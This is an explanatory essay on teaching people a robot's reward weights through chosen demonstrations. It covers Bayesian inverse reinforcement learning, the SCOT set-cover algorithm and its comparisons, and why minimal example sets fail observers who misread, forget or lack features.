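# Why minimal example sets designed for ideal Bayesian learners fail human observers

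## What it means to teach a robot's objective by example

Teaching a robot's objective by example means showing people selected pieces of the robot's behavior so they can work out what it is optimizing and predict what it will do elsewhere. The idea comes from research on human-robot interaction, where the usual example is driving. A self-driving car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the lane it needs. It can speed up and merge ahead of that car, or brake and merge behind it. If it brakes hard, a passenger who knows that it puts safety well above speed will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from this case and argues that the passenger's real problem is not knowing how the car trades off safety against speed.

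Passengers would eventually learn the trade-off by riding along, but Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, points out that this could take hours or even days. In the meantime, a safety driver might fail to take the wheel when it matters, or take it when nothing is wrong. Nobody can list what a car will do in every traffic situation, as engineers can for a robot in a factory. Most of what a passenger happens to see doesn't reveal the trade-off either. On an empty highway, for example, a reckless car and a timid one both hold their lane at the speed limit. The proposal is therefore to deliberately choose situations where cars with different priorities would behave differently.

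Besides comfort, another reason to show people a robot's objective is to help them teach it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that a person will teach a robot their preferences faster if they can see where its current objective is wrong.

### The objective as a weighted sum

In this literature, an environment is one concrete situation. For the car, that means the lanes, the other car's movements, and its own starting position and speed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in that environment. An example is an environment paired with the robot's best trajectory in it.

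"Best" needs a definition. The designer picks some quantities that matter, the reward features, and attaches a weight to each. Writing φ for the list of features, θ for the list of weights and R for the reward, the objective is

R = θ · φ

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Summing R over all the steps of a trajectory gives the trajectory's total reward, and the robot takes the trajectory with the highest total available in its environment. (Many versions also count later steps for less. Huang and colleagues include such a discount in their formula and then switch it off in their experiments.)

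*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the example of a delivery robot on a grid, with reward weights of −3 for going through mud, +3.5 for recharging its battery and −1 for every action. If avoiding the mud takes two extra steps, the detour subtracts 2 from the robot's reward while the mud would subtract 3, so the robot goes around. If the detour takes four extra steps, it subtracts 4, so the robot drives through the mud.

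The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because the features themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes. It does require the same weights to apply in every environment. This makes teaching by example possible, because whatever somebody learns about the weight on mud from one map carries over to the next.

Only the ratios between weights affect behavior, though. Doubling all three of the delivery robot's weights would not change what it does, so an observer could never tell the two versions apart by watching. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one.

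### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behavior and infers a reward that would explain it, assuming that whoever is acting maximizes some reward. Roboticists normally use IRL to let a robot learn from people. For example, a person drives, and the software estimates what the person cares about.

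Here the person and the robot swap roles. The true weights, θ\*, are already in the robot's software, and the human has to infer them from what the robot does. The robot behaves optimally, without exaggerating or acting anything out, so the teacher can only choose the environments. The algorithms in the next section make that choice.

Cognitive scientists have found that people often explain each other's behavior as the more or less efficient pursuit of a goal, and both research groups rely on that work. It is decent support for the general idea that people do IRL, but it doesn't establish that they carry out the calculation below.

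The calculation is Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a set of candidate objectives and a prior probability P(θ) for each. After watching trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, one per environment, the observer's belief in a candidate is

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate and then rescales the results to sum to one. Each factor P(ξ | θ), the likelihood, is how probable the observer would find that trajectory if the robot were optimizing θ. The observer can multiply the factors because only θ and the environment affect what the robot does, so once both are known, one example gives no further information about the next.

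Everything now hangs on the likelihood. The ideal learner uses the strictest one:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ · φ(ξ) ≥ θ · φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ possible in that environment, and 0 otherwise

Here φ(ξ) is the sum of the features over the whole trajectory. The learner keeps a candidate only if no other trajectory would score even slightly higher under it than the robot's, though ties are allowed.

An observer of the delivery robot knows that each step carries a penalty of 1, but not whether the penalty for mud is 1, 3 or 5, and considers the three values equally likely. The robot first takes a two-step detour around the mud. If the penalty for mud were 1, driving through it would have incurred a lower penalty than the detour, so the observer rules out 1 and gives 3 and 5 a probability of one half each. The robot then drives through mud instead of taking a four-step detour. If the penalty for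 mud were 5, the detour would have incurred a lower penalty, so the observer rules out 5 and is certain after two examples that the penalty is 3.

Because the learner's update multiplies zeros and ones, the order of the examples makes no difference and a zero is permanent. A second example that rules out only what the first already ruled out changes nothing, so this learner gains nothing from repetition.

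### What this demands of a person

First, the person has to know all the features. Someone who doesn't know that the robot's objective includes its battery level can't weigh the battery against the mud, and will think the robot took a detour to avoid mud when it was going to recharge. Huang and colleagues assume people have this knowledge. Lee and colleagues assume it too, and in their 2022 experiment they told participants what the features were.

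The person also has to see the trajectory exactly. This is easy on a grid, where the robot is either in a square or not. But a car's position, speed and steering angle vary continuously, and a slight difference in any of them may distinguish two objectives. When a robot learns from a person who physically guides its arm, it can measure the motion precisely at its joints, but somebody watching a car merge has to judge the motion by eye.

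Then there is the comparison with every alternative, which I'd single out — no: which is the heaviest demand of all.

 

For each wrong objective not yet ruled out, the observer has to work out the best trajectory and notice that the robot's differs from it, even when the two earn nearly equal reward. Huang and colleagues doubt that people can tell an optimal trajectory from a nearly optimal one. Lee and colleagues add that people think of only a few alternatives, mostly coherent ones such as "it could have avoided the mud altogether". Standard IRL software generates alternatives by changing one action at a time along the path and having the robot continue optimally from there. In some of these, the robot avoids mud early on and drives through it later, which isn't optimal under any set of weights in the delivery task.

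Finally, the person must remember every example and which objectives each one ruled out. Lee and colleagues let participants rewatch the demonstrations before the test, which helped them remember the examples, but participants still had to keep track of the ruled-out objectives themselves.

An experimenter can make the task somewhat easier by listing the features, drawing the world on a grid and allowing replays. The observer must still compare what the robot did with the alternatives, and the whole inference depends on that comparison. Softer likelihoods, which only partly discount an objective that nearly fits, are one way to model an observer who can't make the comparison exactly.

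### Why not just state the weights?

Telling people the numbers in θ\* may not teach them what the robot will do, because people struggle to turn numbers into behavior. Huang and colleagues describe the simulated car in their 2017 driving study as not overly cautious, even though its weights suggest an extremely nervous driver, with −64 on closeness to the other car and between −0.1 and −1 on everything else. The closeness feature fades quickly with distance, and they put only the other four features on a common scale from 0 to 1, so the size of the −64 means little until somebody works out the trajectories.

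Lee and colleagues cite as support an experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Participants received the weights as prices, such as a dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether a robot's route through a building was the best available at those prices. Half of them also saw up to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what each would gain and lose. This group's odds of judging correctly were about 3.8 times as high as the other group's (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). All 99 participants in the analysis had shown that they could add up the cost of a route. Even so, the fitted coefficients imply that when a better route existed, a typical participant judged correctly only about 44% of the time without the alternatives, compared with roughly 75% with them. So people who can work out what a plan costs may still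 fail to think of a better one. But the participants evaluated a route they were shown, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they would have predicted one.

In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) directly tested how well 204 people could predict a robot's behavior in two gridworlds. One group saw the numerical weights, which stayed on screen throughout. Another saw demonstrations interspersed with tests and feedback, and a third got both. Everyone then drew the path they expected the robot to take on new maps, and Lee scored the paths by regret, the reward lost relative to the optimal path. Mean regret was 0.66 with weights alone, 0.24 with demonstrations and 0.22 with both.

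The demonstration group also received tests and feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing people behavior instead of numbers. In the companion experiment from the same thesis, a fixed sequence of demonstrations without tests or feedback gave 0.42, which is still better than the weights-only result, though the comparison is across two studies. Most of the gap between the weights-only and demonstration groups also came from the harder gridworld, where the robot has to decide early whether fetching a skateboard will be worthwhile over the whole route. There the weights-only group averaged 1.07 and the demonstration group 0.33. In the delivery gridworld the averages were 0.25 and 0.16, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

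By contrast, Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, found that giving people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex objectives, although understanding fell as the number of features rose. Part of the disagreement may come from how the demonstrations were chosen. Sanneman and Shah used a method that picks moments where the best action is much better than the worst, while Lee used one built to teach the objective. Lee thinks the best method depends on the task, which seems right. Examples are then worth using when working out the robot's behavior from its reward weights takes real planning.

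### Prediction as the test of understanding

Asking people to state the weights in a robot's objective is a poor way to check whether the teaching worked. Lee tried this in a delivery gridworld, and after demonstrations with tests and feedback, only 40 of 68 participants got even the signs of the weights right. Yet the group's paths on new maps lost less reward, on average, than a single wasted step would. Huang and colleagues had anticipated something like this, arguing that a passenger needs a feel for the trade-offs but doesn't need the equation.

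Asking people whether they understand is a worse test. In Lee's comparison, the weights-only group rated their understanding higher than the demonstration group did (4.21 versus 3.65 out of 5), but predicted less accurately.

Researchers test what a person has learned by asking them to predict the robot's behavior in environments they haven't seen, because in a familiar one they could answer from memory. Lee and colleagues had participants draw the robot's path. Huang and colleagues had participants pick the car's trajectory from four options, because people asked to drive like the car tend to drive like themselves. Neither format shows how a participant arrived at the answer. Someone could get it right by copying the most similar example, without inferring any objective. That hardly matters to the passenger in the merging car, provided the prediction is right.

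The ideal learner passes any such test once the examples have ruled out every objective that would make the car behave differently, and more examples don't help it. A teacher who assumed the passenger learns the same way would stop there, perhaps after one example, but the passenger might still be unable to predict what the car will do.

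## How the smallest sufficient set of examples is computed

An observer with only three candidate penalties for mud can check them one at a time. In practice, weights can take any value, so the algorithms that choose examples work with inequalities instead of a list of candidates.

### From an example to a constraint

Suppose again that the delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step, and let m be the unknown penalty for a patch of mud. The robot takes a two-step detour around one patch, so m is at least 2, and it drives through a patch to avoid a four-step detour, so m is at most 4. Together the two examples narrow m to the range from 2 to 4, which may be enough. Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so as long as the robot only weighs one patch against a detour, any m between 2 and 4 produces the same behavior as the true value of 3.

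The general version compares feature counts. Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the robot accumulates if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, meaning its rule for what to do in every state. If the robot chose a, then for every other action b

θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

At the two-step detour, the difference in feature counts is −1 for mud and +2 for steps. The weights are −m and −1, so the inequality is m − 2 ≥ 0, as before.

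One trajectory usually gives several constraints. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) gives the example of a delivery that takes ten actions, including two to avoid mud. If each action carries a penalty of 1, the penalty for mud must be at least 2, and the reward for the delivery must be at least 10.

Each set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. A constraint limits the weights to a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Several half-spaces overlap in a cone with its tip at the origin, since only the ratios between weights matter.

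Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. When the reward is a weighted sum, the answer is the cone where the half-spaces from every state overlap. This is the policy's behavior equivalence class, or BEC:

BEC(π) = all θ with θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0, for every state s, every optimal action a and every alternative b

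Changing one action at a time is enough, because a policy that no single change can improve is already optimal. The equivalence class of a set of examples D, written BEC(D), uses only the states the robot visits in those examples. BEC(D) can't be smaller than BEC(π), and the examples are sufficient when the two are equal.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this on a grid of two rows and three columns. The exit is in the top left corner, the cell to its right is grey and the others are white. The reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before. From the top right corner, the robot takes the long way around the grey cell. Its whole policy reduces to two constraints: white cells have no positive reward, and the penalty for the grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³).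 A single demonstration from the top right corner implies both. They also show a demonstration from a less useful starting point. It implies only that neither color has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, so someone who saw only that demonstration could still believe the two colors have the same penalty.

### Counting the examples a teacher needs

Computer scientists first studied minimal teaching sets for simple yes-or-no rules. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) define the teaching dimension of a family of rules as the number of labeled examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest rule in the family, meaning the one that needs the most examples even when the teacher picks the best ones. The teacher must succeed with every learner that chooses only rules consistent with the examples. This requirement prevents the teacher and learner from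 agreeing on a code in which the choice of examples names the rule.

Six points can teach the rule "inside this rectangle," however large the grid is. Two are opposite corners of the rectangle, labeled as inside, and the other four are labeled as outside, one just beyond each side. The outside points have to touch the rectangle, because if one were a cell further away, the learner couldn't tell whether the rectangle extended one cell further too.

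Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of picking as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Here the items are the wrong rules, and each example is the set of wrong rules it refutes. Set cover is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set of examples. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the example that refutes the most remaining wrong rules, is fast and comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

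For a robot's weights, though, the wrong objectives are infinite in number.

### Shrinking the volume of possible weights

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, avoided this by measuring volume. Their program draws random weight vectors from a box and uses the fraction that satisfies all the constraints so far to estimate the learner's remaining uncertainty. It then adds the demonstration that shrinks this fraction most, and repeats. The resulting set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best possible set of the same size would remove. This guarantee holds at least when the robot's policy involves no randomness and the volume estimates are right.

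In two of the four navigation tasks tested, a single demonstration was enough. One of these had two kinds of terrain, and the penalty for crossing the dark kind was ten times that for the light. The program started the robot at the point where the short dark route and the long light route earned nearly the same reward, and the robot took the long one. Starting almost anywhere else would have made its choice easier to explain in other ways. The other two tasks each had two goals, and a single trajectory to one goal wasn't enough because it could also mean that the robot was avoiding the other.

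With random starting points, a software learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do similarly well on the one-demonstration tasks, and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks.

Brown and Niekum found several problems with using volume. The user has to choose how small the volume must be, and no fixed threshold guarantees good behavior. Random sampling also estimates volume badly when there are many features. Worst, the method can stop far too early. If two actions are equally good in some state and the robot demonstrates both, the learner concludes that they have exactly equal value. All the remaining weights then lie on a flat slice of the space, which has no volume. The program therefore calculates zero uncertainty and stops, even if the learner still knows nothing about some of the features.

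### Covering the boundaries instead

Brown and Niekum's alternative never measures volume. A cone with flat sides is fully described by those sides, and on a finite grid there are finitely many of them. So the infinite problem becomes an ordinary set cover problem, where the items are the sides of BEC(π) and each example covers the sides it implies. They call the algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. It works as follows:

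1. Compute the robot's optimal policy from its true weights, and the feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. List the constraints from every state, scale them to the same length, and drop duplicates.
3. Delete the redundant constraints. For each constraint, take it off the list and use linear programming to check whether the remaining ones already force it to hold. If they do, leave it off for good.
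4. Generate a candidate trajectory from each possible starting state (several, if the policy has a random element) and note which of the surviving constraints it implies.
5. Add the candidate that implies the most constraints not yet covered. Repeat until none are left.

The delivery robot shows what this does. Say there are five candidate examples, with the step cost known to be 1 and the true mud penalty 3:

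- The robot takes a two-step detour around two patches in a row, so m ≥ 1.
- It takes a two-step detour around one patch, so m ≥ 2.
- It drives through one patch instead of taking a four-step detour, so m ≤ 4.
- It drives through one patch instead of taking a six-step detour, so m ≤ 6.
- On a longer route, it makes both the two-step detour around one patch and the drive through another that saves four steps.

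Linear programming removes m ≥ 1 and m ≤ 6, because m ≥ 2 and m ≤ 4 already imply them. The long route covers both remaining constraints, so SCOT selects that one example and stops.

The procedure removes repetition in two places, which is correct for the ideal learner. Step 3 deletes every constraint that the others imply, so an example whose only contribution is m ≥ 1 has no value. Step 5 counts only constraints that the set does not already cover, so once the long route is in the set, a separate example of the two-step detour has no value either.

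It also pushes the selection toward close decisions. Avoiding two patches with a two-step detour saves the robot 4 points of reward. Avoiding one patch with the same detour saves only 1 point, and so does driving through a patch instead of taking a four-step detour. SCOT keeps only the tight constraints, which come from choices where the alternative was almost as good. An observer who misreads one of these choices has no second example to correct the mistake.

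### What the procedure guarantees

SCOT always terminates, and on a finite grid the finished set implies every constraint in BEC(π). A learner who applies these constraints without error is left with only the weights under which the robot's policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum prove that three standard kinds of IRL software behave this way, but only if the software assumes error-free demonstrations. Bayesian IRL normally uses a softer likelihood that allows for some suboptimal actions. It matches the ideal learner's all-or-nothing rule only in the limit where suboptimal actions have zero probability.

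A small gap remains even then, because the robot's action ties with another one when the weights are exactly on the boundary. An observer who settled on a mud penalty of exactly 2 would have no reason to prefer the two-step detour to driving through. Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the equivalence class will do unless they reward every state equally, so they don't exclude this case. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) exclude it by requiring the demonstrated action to be strictly better than every alternative.

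The size of the set is only approximately minimal. When the goal is to cover everything with as few examples as possible, the usual guarantee for the greedy method is the logarithmic one that Goldman and Kearns cite. Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, but that stronger ratio applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of examples.

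Bharti and colleagues derive a guarantee of this kind for a related learner, which copies actions directly without inferring an objective. They use the same two stages, linear programs followed by set cover. Each state implies at most one constraint per alternative action, so the greedy set exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. They also prove that finding the minimum is NP-hard, and their 2024 conference version, *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, states that this holds for more than two actions.

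One test case shows how small these sets can get. A board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, and the rule is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, and two of them are enough to teach the whole rule. On one board, the best diamond is in slot 1 and the diamond in slot 6 has one fewer edge. Picking slot 1 proves that a single edge outweighs the largest possible difference in position. The other board has a tie for the most edges, and picking the rightmost of the tied diamonds proves that position also matters.

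### How SCOT compares with earlier methods

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each example was a single action in a single cell. A software learner estimated the weights from the selected examples and used those weights to plan a policy. It treated the demonstrations as almost certainly optimal, so it was close to an ideal learner. For the volume method, Brown and Niekum replaced the threshold with a simpler rule of stopping when no further example reduced the estimated volume. The table gives averages over the grids.

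| Method | Examples | Cells with a wrong action | Reward lost | Time to choose examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 s |
| Volume method, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 s |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| Random examples | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.97 s |
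| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 s |

The volume method took nearly three hours and produced the smallest sets, but they weren't sufficient, because the learner chose wrongly in almost a fifth of the cells. SCOT took about a second and left almost no errors. In a further test on 6-by-6 grids, SCOT selected more demonstrations as the number of features rose, as it should. The volume method's sets stopped growing and were consistently too small with ten or more features, even though Brown and Niekum had removed the problem of tied actions.

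Random examples did better than I'd have guessed — better, certainly, than the volume method.

After seeing a random set of examples about the same size as SCOT's, the learner chose wrongly in 10% of the cells but lost only 0.015 in reward, so most of its mistakes were presumably in cases where the alternatives were nearly as good. Using SCOT's set instead therefore mainly improves these close decisions.

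The last row of the table shows the effect of skipping only the step that deletes redundant constraints. The sets became almost four times as large, but the learner's performance barely changed, and Brown and Niekum attribute the small difference to chance. The roughly 50 extra examples did not help this learner because it had made no mistakes for them to correct.

When each example is a whole trajectory, the sets are much smaller. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues ran SCOT on a delivery gridworld with 25,600 possible demonstrations, and it selected two.

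### What the method is for

Brown and Niekum designed SCOT for machine learners, partly to measure how hard a task is to teach so that researchers could compare benchmarks. They also wanted to test active learners, programs that choose situations and ask a teacher what to do in them. An active learner should not need fewer examples than a teacher who already knows the answer would give, so the size of SCOT's set is an approximate lower bound. On 100 random grids, one recent questioning strategy came close to this bound, while another ended up no better than asking at random.

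A learner can also use SCOT to infer an objective by assuming that a helpful teacher chose its examples. It favors an objective more when the behavior is optimal under it and when the examples would have been a good choice for teaching it. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner learned more efficiently than standard Bayesian IRL.

Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot could convey its intentions by showing people a few maximally informative examples, but they list this as a possible application and didn't test it. Lee and colleagues, who later tried SCOT's sets on people, note that SCOT wasn't designed for human learners. Cakmak and Lopes recruited people as teachers, not learners. Without guidance, only 5 of 40 chose an optimal set. Of another 40, whom they advised to pick places where other routes were also good options, 17 chose one. Most people evidently wouldn't think to show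 close decisions.

### Teaching across several maps

Brown and Niekum's teacher works on one map and chooses where the robot starts. Examples that suffice on one map may not suffice on another. The range from 2 to 4 for the mud penalty was enough only because the robot met one patch at a time. If the robot must choose between crossing three patches in a row and taking an eight-step detour, it will take the detour at a penalty of 3 but drive through the mud at 2.5.

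Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend set cover to this problem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback on one map can fail to rule out wrong weights if another map involves trade-offs that the first can't produce. Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT, first greedily picks maps that together provide all the constraints, then greedily picks feedback within those maps. Besides demonstrations, the feedback can be a comparison of two trajectories, a correction, or an emergency stop.

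The algorithm was tested on two kinds of gridworld, each with 50 maps, and 10 of the maps were held out for evaluation. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 maps in the first world and 5.5 in the second. The learner then lost no reward on the held-out maps in the first world and almost none in the second. Sampling the same amount of feedback evenly across maps led to larger losses in both worlds.

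Larian and colleagues' July 2026 paper still assumes an ideal learner when selecting examples. They derive their constraints in the limit where the teacher never errs and every inequality holds with certainty. A constraint counts once, however many examples support it. They remove exact duplicates but may keep constraints that others imply, so the list can contain some unintended redundancy. All the learners in their experiments are simulated. They leave noisy human feedback to future work, meaning noise from a person teaching a machine rather than from a person watching one.

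## Why the smallest set breaks when an observer misreads an example

The ideal learner needs each constraint only once because it never makes a mistake. A person might. The delivery robot can illustrate what follows from a single error, using invented numbers instead of experimental data. As before, crossing a patch of mud costs the robot as much as 3 extra steps. The observer knows that mud doesn't earn the robot anything, but has to work out the penalty, m, from two examples:

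- Example A: the robot takes a detour of two extra steps around a patch, so m is at least 2.
- Example B: the robot drives through a patch because going around would add four steps, so m is at most 4.

An observer who reads both A and B correctly can predict whether the robot will take any detour around a single patch. The table omits exact ties.

| The observer… | Values of m left | Expects a two-step detour? | Expects a four-step detour? |
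|---|---|---|---|
| reads both correctly | 2 to 4 | Yes | No |
| misses A | 0 to 4 | Unsure | No |
| misses B | 2 or more | Yes | Unsure |
| reads A but mistakes B for a detour | 4 or more | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

Someone who misses A might think the robot doesn't mind mud at all, while someone who misses B might expect it to go ten steps out of its way to avoid mud. But in both cases the true value, 3, is still among the observer's candidates, and another example of the same kind would correct the mistake.

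Misreading B is worse. Suppose the observer loses track of which square was muddy and thinks the robot went around it. They conclude that m is at least 4, which rules out the true value. The robot then drives through another patch to avoid a four-step detour, and the observer correctly concludes that m is at most 4. Only a penalty of exactly 4 fits both conclusions, but at that value the robot would have no preference between the two routes, so an observer who excludes ties is left with no possible value for m.

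Of the three candidate penalties from earlier (1, 3 and 5), A rules out 1, the misread B rules out 3, and the new example rules out 5. Every candidate now has probability zero, so the observer can't rescale the probabilities to sum to one. A person would probably suspect that they had misread an example, but the ideal learner's likelihood doesn't include that possibility.

### How much repetition helps

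Suppose a set has n constraints and the robot shows each one r times, in separate examples. The observer reads each example correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and learns nothing from the ones they miss. The chance of missing all r examples of a constraint is (1 − p)^r, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^r. The chance of learning every constraint is

(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

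With two constraints and p = 0.8, this probability is 0.64 if each is shown once, 0.92 if shown twice and 0.98 if shown three times. Showing each a second time prevents more than three quarters of the failures. With five constraints, the figures are 0.33, 0.82 and 0.96, so a minimal set is more likely to fail when the objective has more constraints.

This formula covers only missed examples. If the observer sometimes misreads an example and eliminates every hypothesis that seems not to fit it, repetition makes the observer more likely to discard the truth. Suppose each example has a 10% chance of causing this error. The truth then survives two examples with probability 0.81, but six with probability only 0.53. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) compares this kind of learner with a more careful one, who counts how many examples each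 hypothesis seems to fit and picks the hypothesis with the highest count.

One worked case has two hypotheses and two examples, either of which tells the hypotheses apart. When checking whether a hypothesis fits, the learner errs 10% of the time on the easier example and 20% on the harder one. To identify the right hypothesis from a single example, the learner has to judge both hypotheses correctly. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the harder example and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the easier one. With both examples, the counting learner's probability of success rises to 0.89, but a strict eliminator ends up with only the right hypothesis with probability 0.71, which is worse than with the easier example alone.

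Telle and colleagues also state a general theorem that more examples can't hurt a learner who counts, provided that on any given example the learner is equally likely to misjudge every hypothesis and that chance is below one half. This is too strong. If the error rates on the two examples were 1% and 40%, adding the harder example would lower the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.83, because the learner gives the barely readable example the same vote as the clear one. An extra example that distinguishes the hypotheses does always help when there are only two hypotheses and the error rates are equal. The theorem's premise is also doubtful for the robot, because it is easier to see that a mud penalty of 20 doesn't fit example B than to see that 4.5 doesn't.

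Choosing examples that the observer reads correctly can matter as much as repeating them. Telle and colleagues tested this on a small language model, GPT-5-nano, by asking which of five primes divides a given number. When they used numbers on which the model rarely failed simple divisibility checks, it gave the wrong prime less than 10% of the time. Other numbers also identified a single prime, but some led to errors more than half of the time. But when the model had to combine two numbers to find the answer, the selection rules that had worked for single numbers left error rates of 39% to 100%.

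An observer may also read every example correctly but be slow to give up an objective. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, model this with a learner that multiplies a hypothesis's score by 1 − η each time an example contradicts it, where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the learner is the strict eliminator. Suppose η is 0.5 and the observer starts with equal belief in mud penalties of 1, 3 and 5. After A and B, the scores are in the ratio ½ : 1 : ½, so the observer gives the true value a probability of only 0.5. Showing both examples twice raises this to 0.67, three times to 0.80 and four times to 0.89.

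A teacher usually has to guess both the learner's starting beliefs and η. Devidze and colleagues prove that if the teacher's estimate of each initial probability is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target. No such limit applies to η. However small the target error, in some tasks a teacher with the wrong η leaves the learner wrong at least half of the time. In simulations of people learning to tell moths from butterflies, teachers who overestimated η left learners with high error, and those who underestimated it used too many examples. Stopping at the wrong time appeared to be the main cause of failure. A teacher who computes a minimal set for the ideal learner assumes η = 1, the largest possible overestimate.

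Forgetting is another reason to repeat examples. In *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018) use a standard memory model in which the chance of recalling an item halves after a certain number of steps, and each successful recall lengthens that half-life. For the items they call difficult, the half-life is 8 flashcards after one success and 64 after two. At each step, their program picks the flashcard with the largest expected benefit, given the learner's answers so far. They prove that this schedule is close to the best possible when memory is strong enough. In an experiment with German vocabulary, participants taught this way gained 0.57 on average, compared with 0.46 for a fixed rotation. The half-lives don't carry over to robots, because words are separate items, whereas an observer has to combine constraints. Letting people replay the examples,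 as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the need for memory.

### Errors that repetition can't fix

The formula assumes that failures are independent. Someone who never notices the mud will fail on every showing.

If 80% of people always read the mud examples correctly and 20% never do, the average success rate per example is still 0.8, but repetition has no effect. After one showing of A and B, 80% have learned both constraints, more than the 64% expected if errors were independent. After a hundred showings, the figure is still 80%. A teacher who knows only the average success rate therefore can't tell whether repeating the examples will help. They would also need to know whether the same people keep failing.

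Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, analyze learners who lack some of the features in the true objective, and define a quantity called the teaching risk. For a learner who lacks only one feature, the teaching risk is the absolute value of that feature's weight after the weight vector is scaled to length one. The delivery robot's weights are −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 per step, so the risk is 0.64 for an observer who ignores mud and 0.21 for one who ignores steps.

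If a learner matches the robot's behavior perfectly on the features they can perceive, the reward they lose is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their feature totals and the robot's, so a high risk allows large losses. Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right. The robot goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. To a learner who can perceive only the middle cell, going left and moving back and forth between the first two cells would look identical, but it earns the lowest rewards in the row. The learner can't work out which direction is better from more demonstrations of the robot going right.

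Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical assumption about the available behaviors, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the robot's best behavior looks suboptimal under every objective the learner can express. A simple version of this occurs in the mud example, where a two-step detour looks like a waste to someone who doesn't know about mud. They propose teaching the missing features, starting with whichever one reduces the risk most. Telling a person that the brown squares are mud and that the robot dislikes mud could help more than any number of extra examples.

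### Close decisions leave little to notice

Even an observer who knows every feature may find a minimal set hard to read, because the examples that narrow the weights most come from choices where the options are nearly equal. Suppose the robot takes a detour of d steps around k patches, which shows that m is at least d/k. An observer who is considering some lower value of m has to notice that, under that value, the detour is worse than the mud by

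d − km

In example A, the difference is half a step for a candidate penalty of 1.5 and a tenth of a step for 1.9. The ideal learner rejects both outright, but an observer who accepts nearly optimal behavior would keep them.

Making the whole choice bigger helps somewhat. A four-step detour around two patches gives the same constraint as A, m ≥ 2, but doubles the difference for every wrong candidate. The ratio between the options stays the same, so this won't help an observer who judges by ratios.

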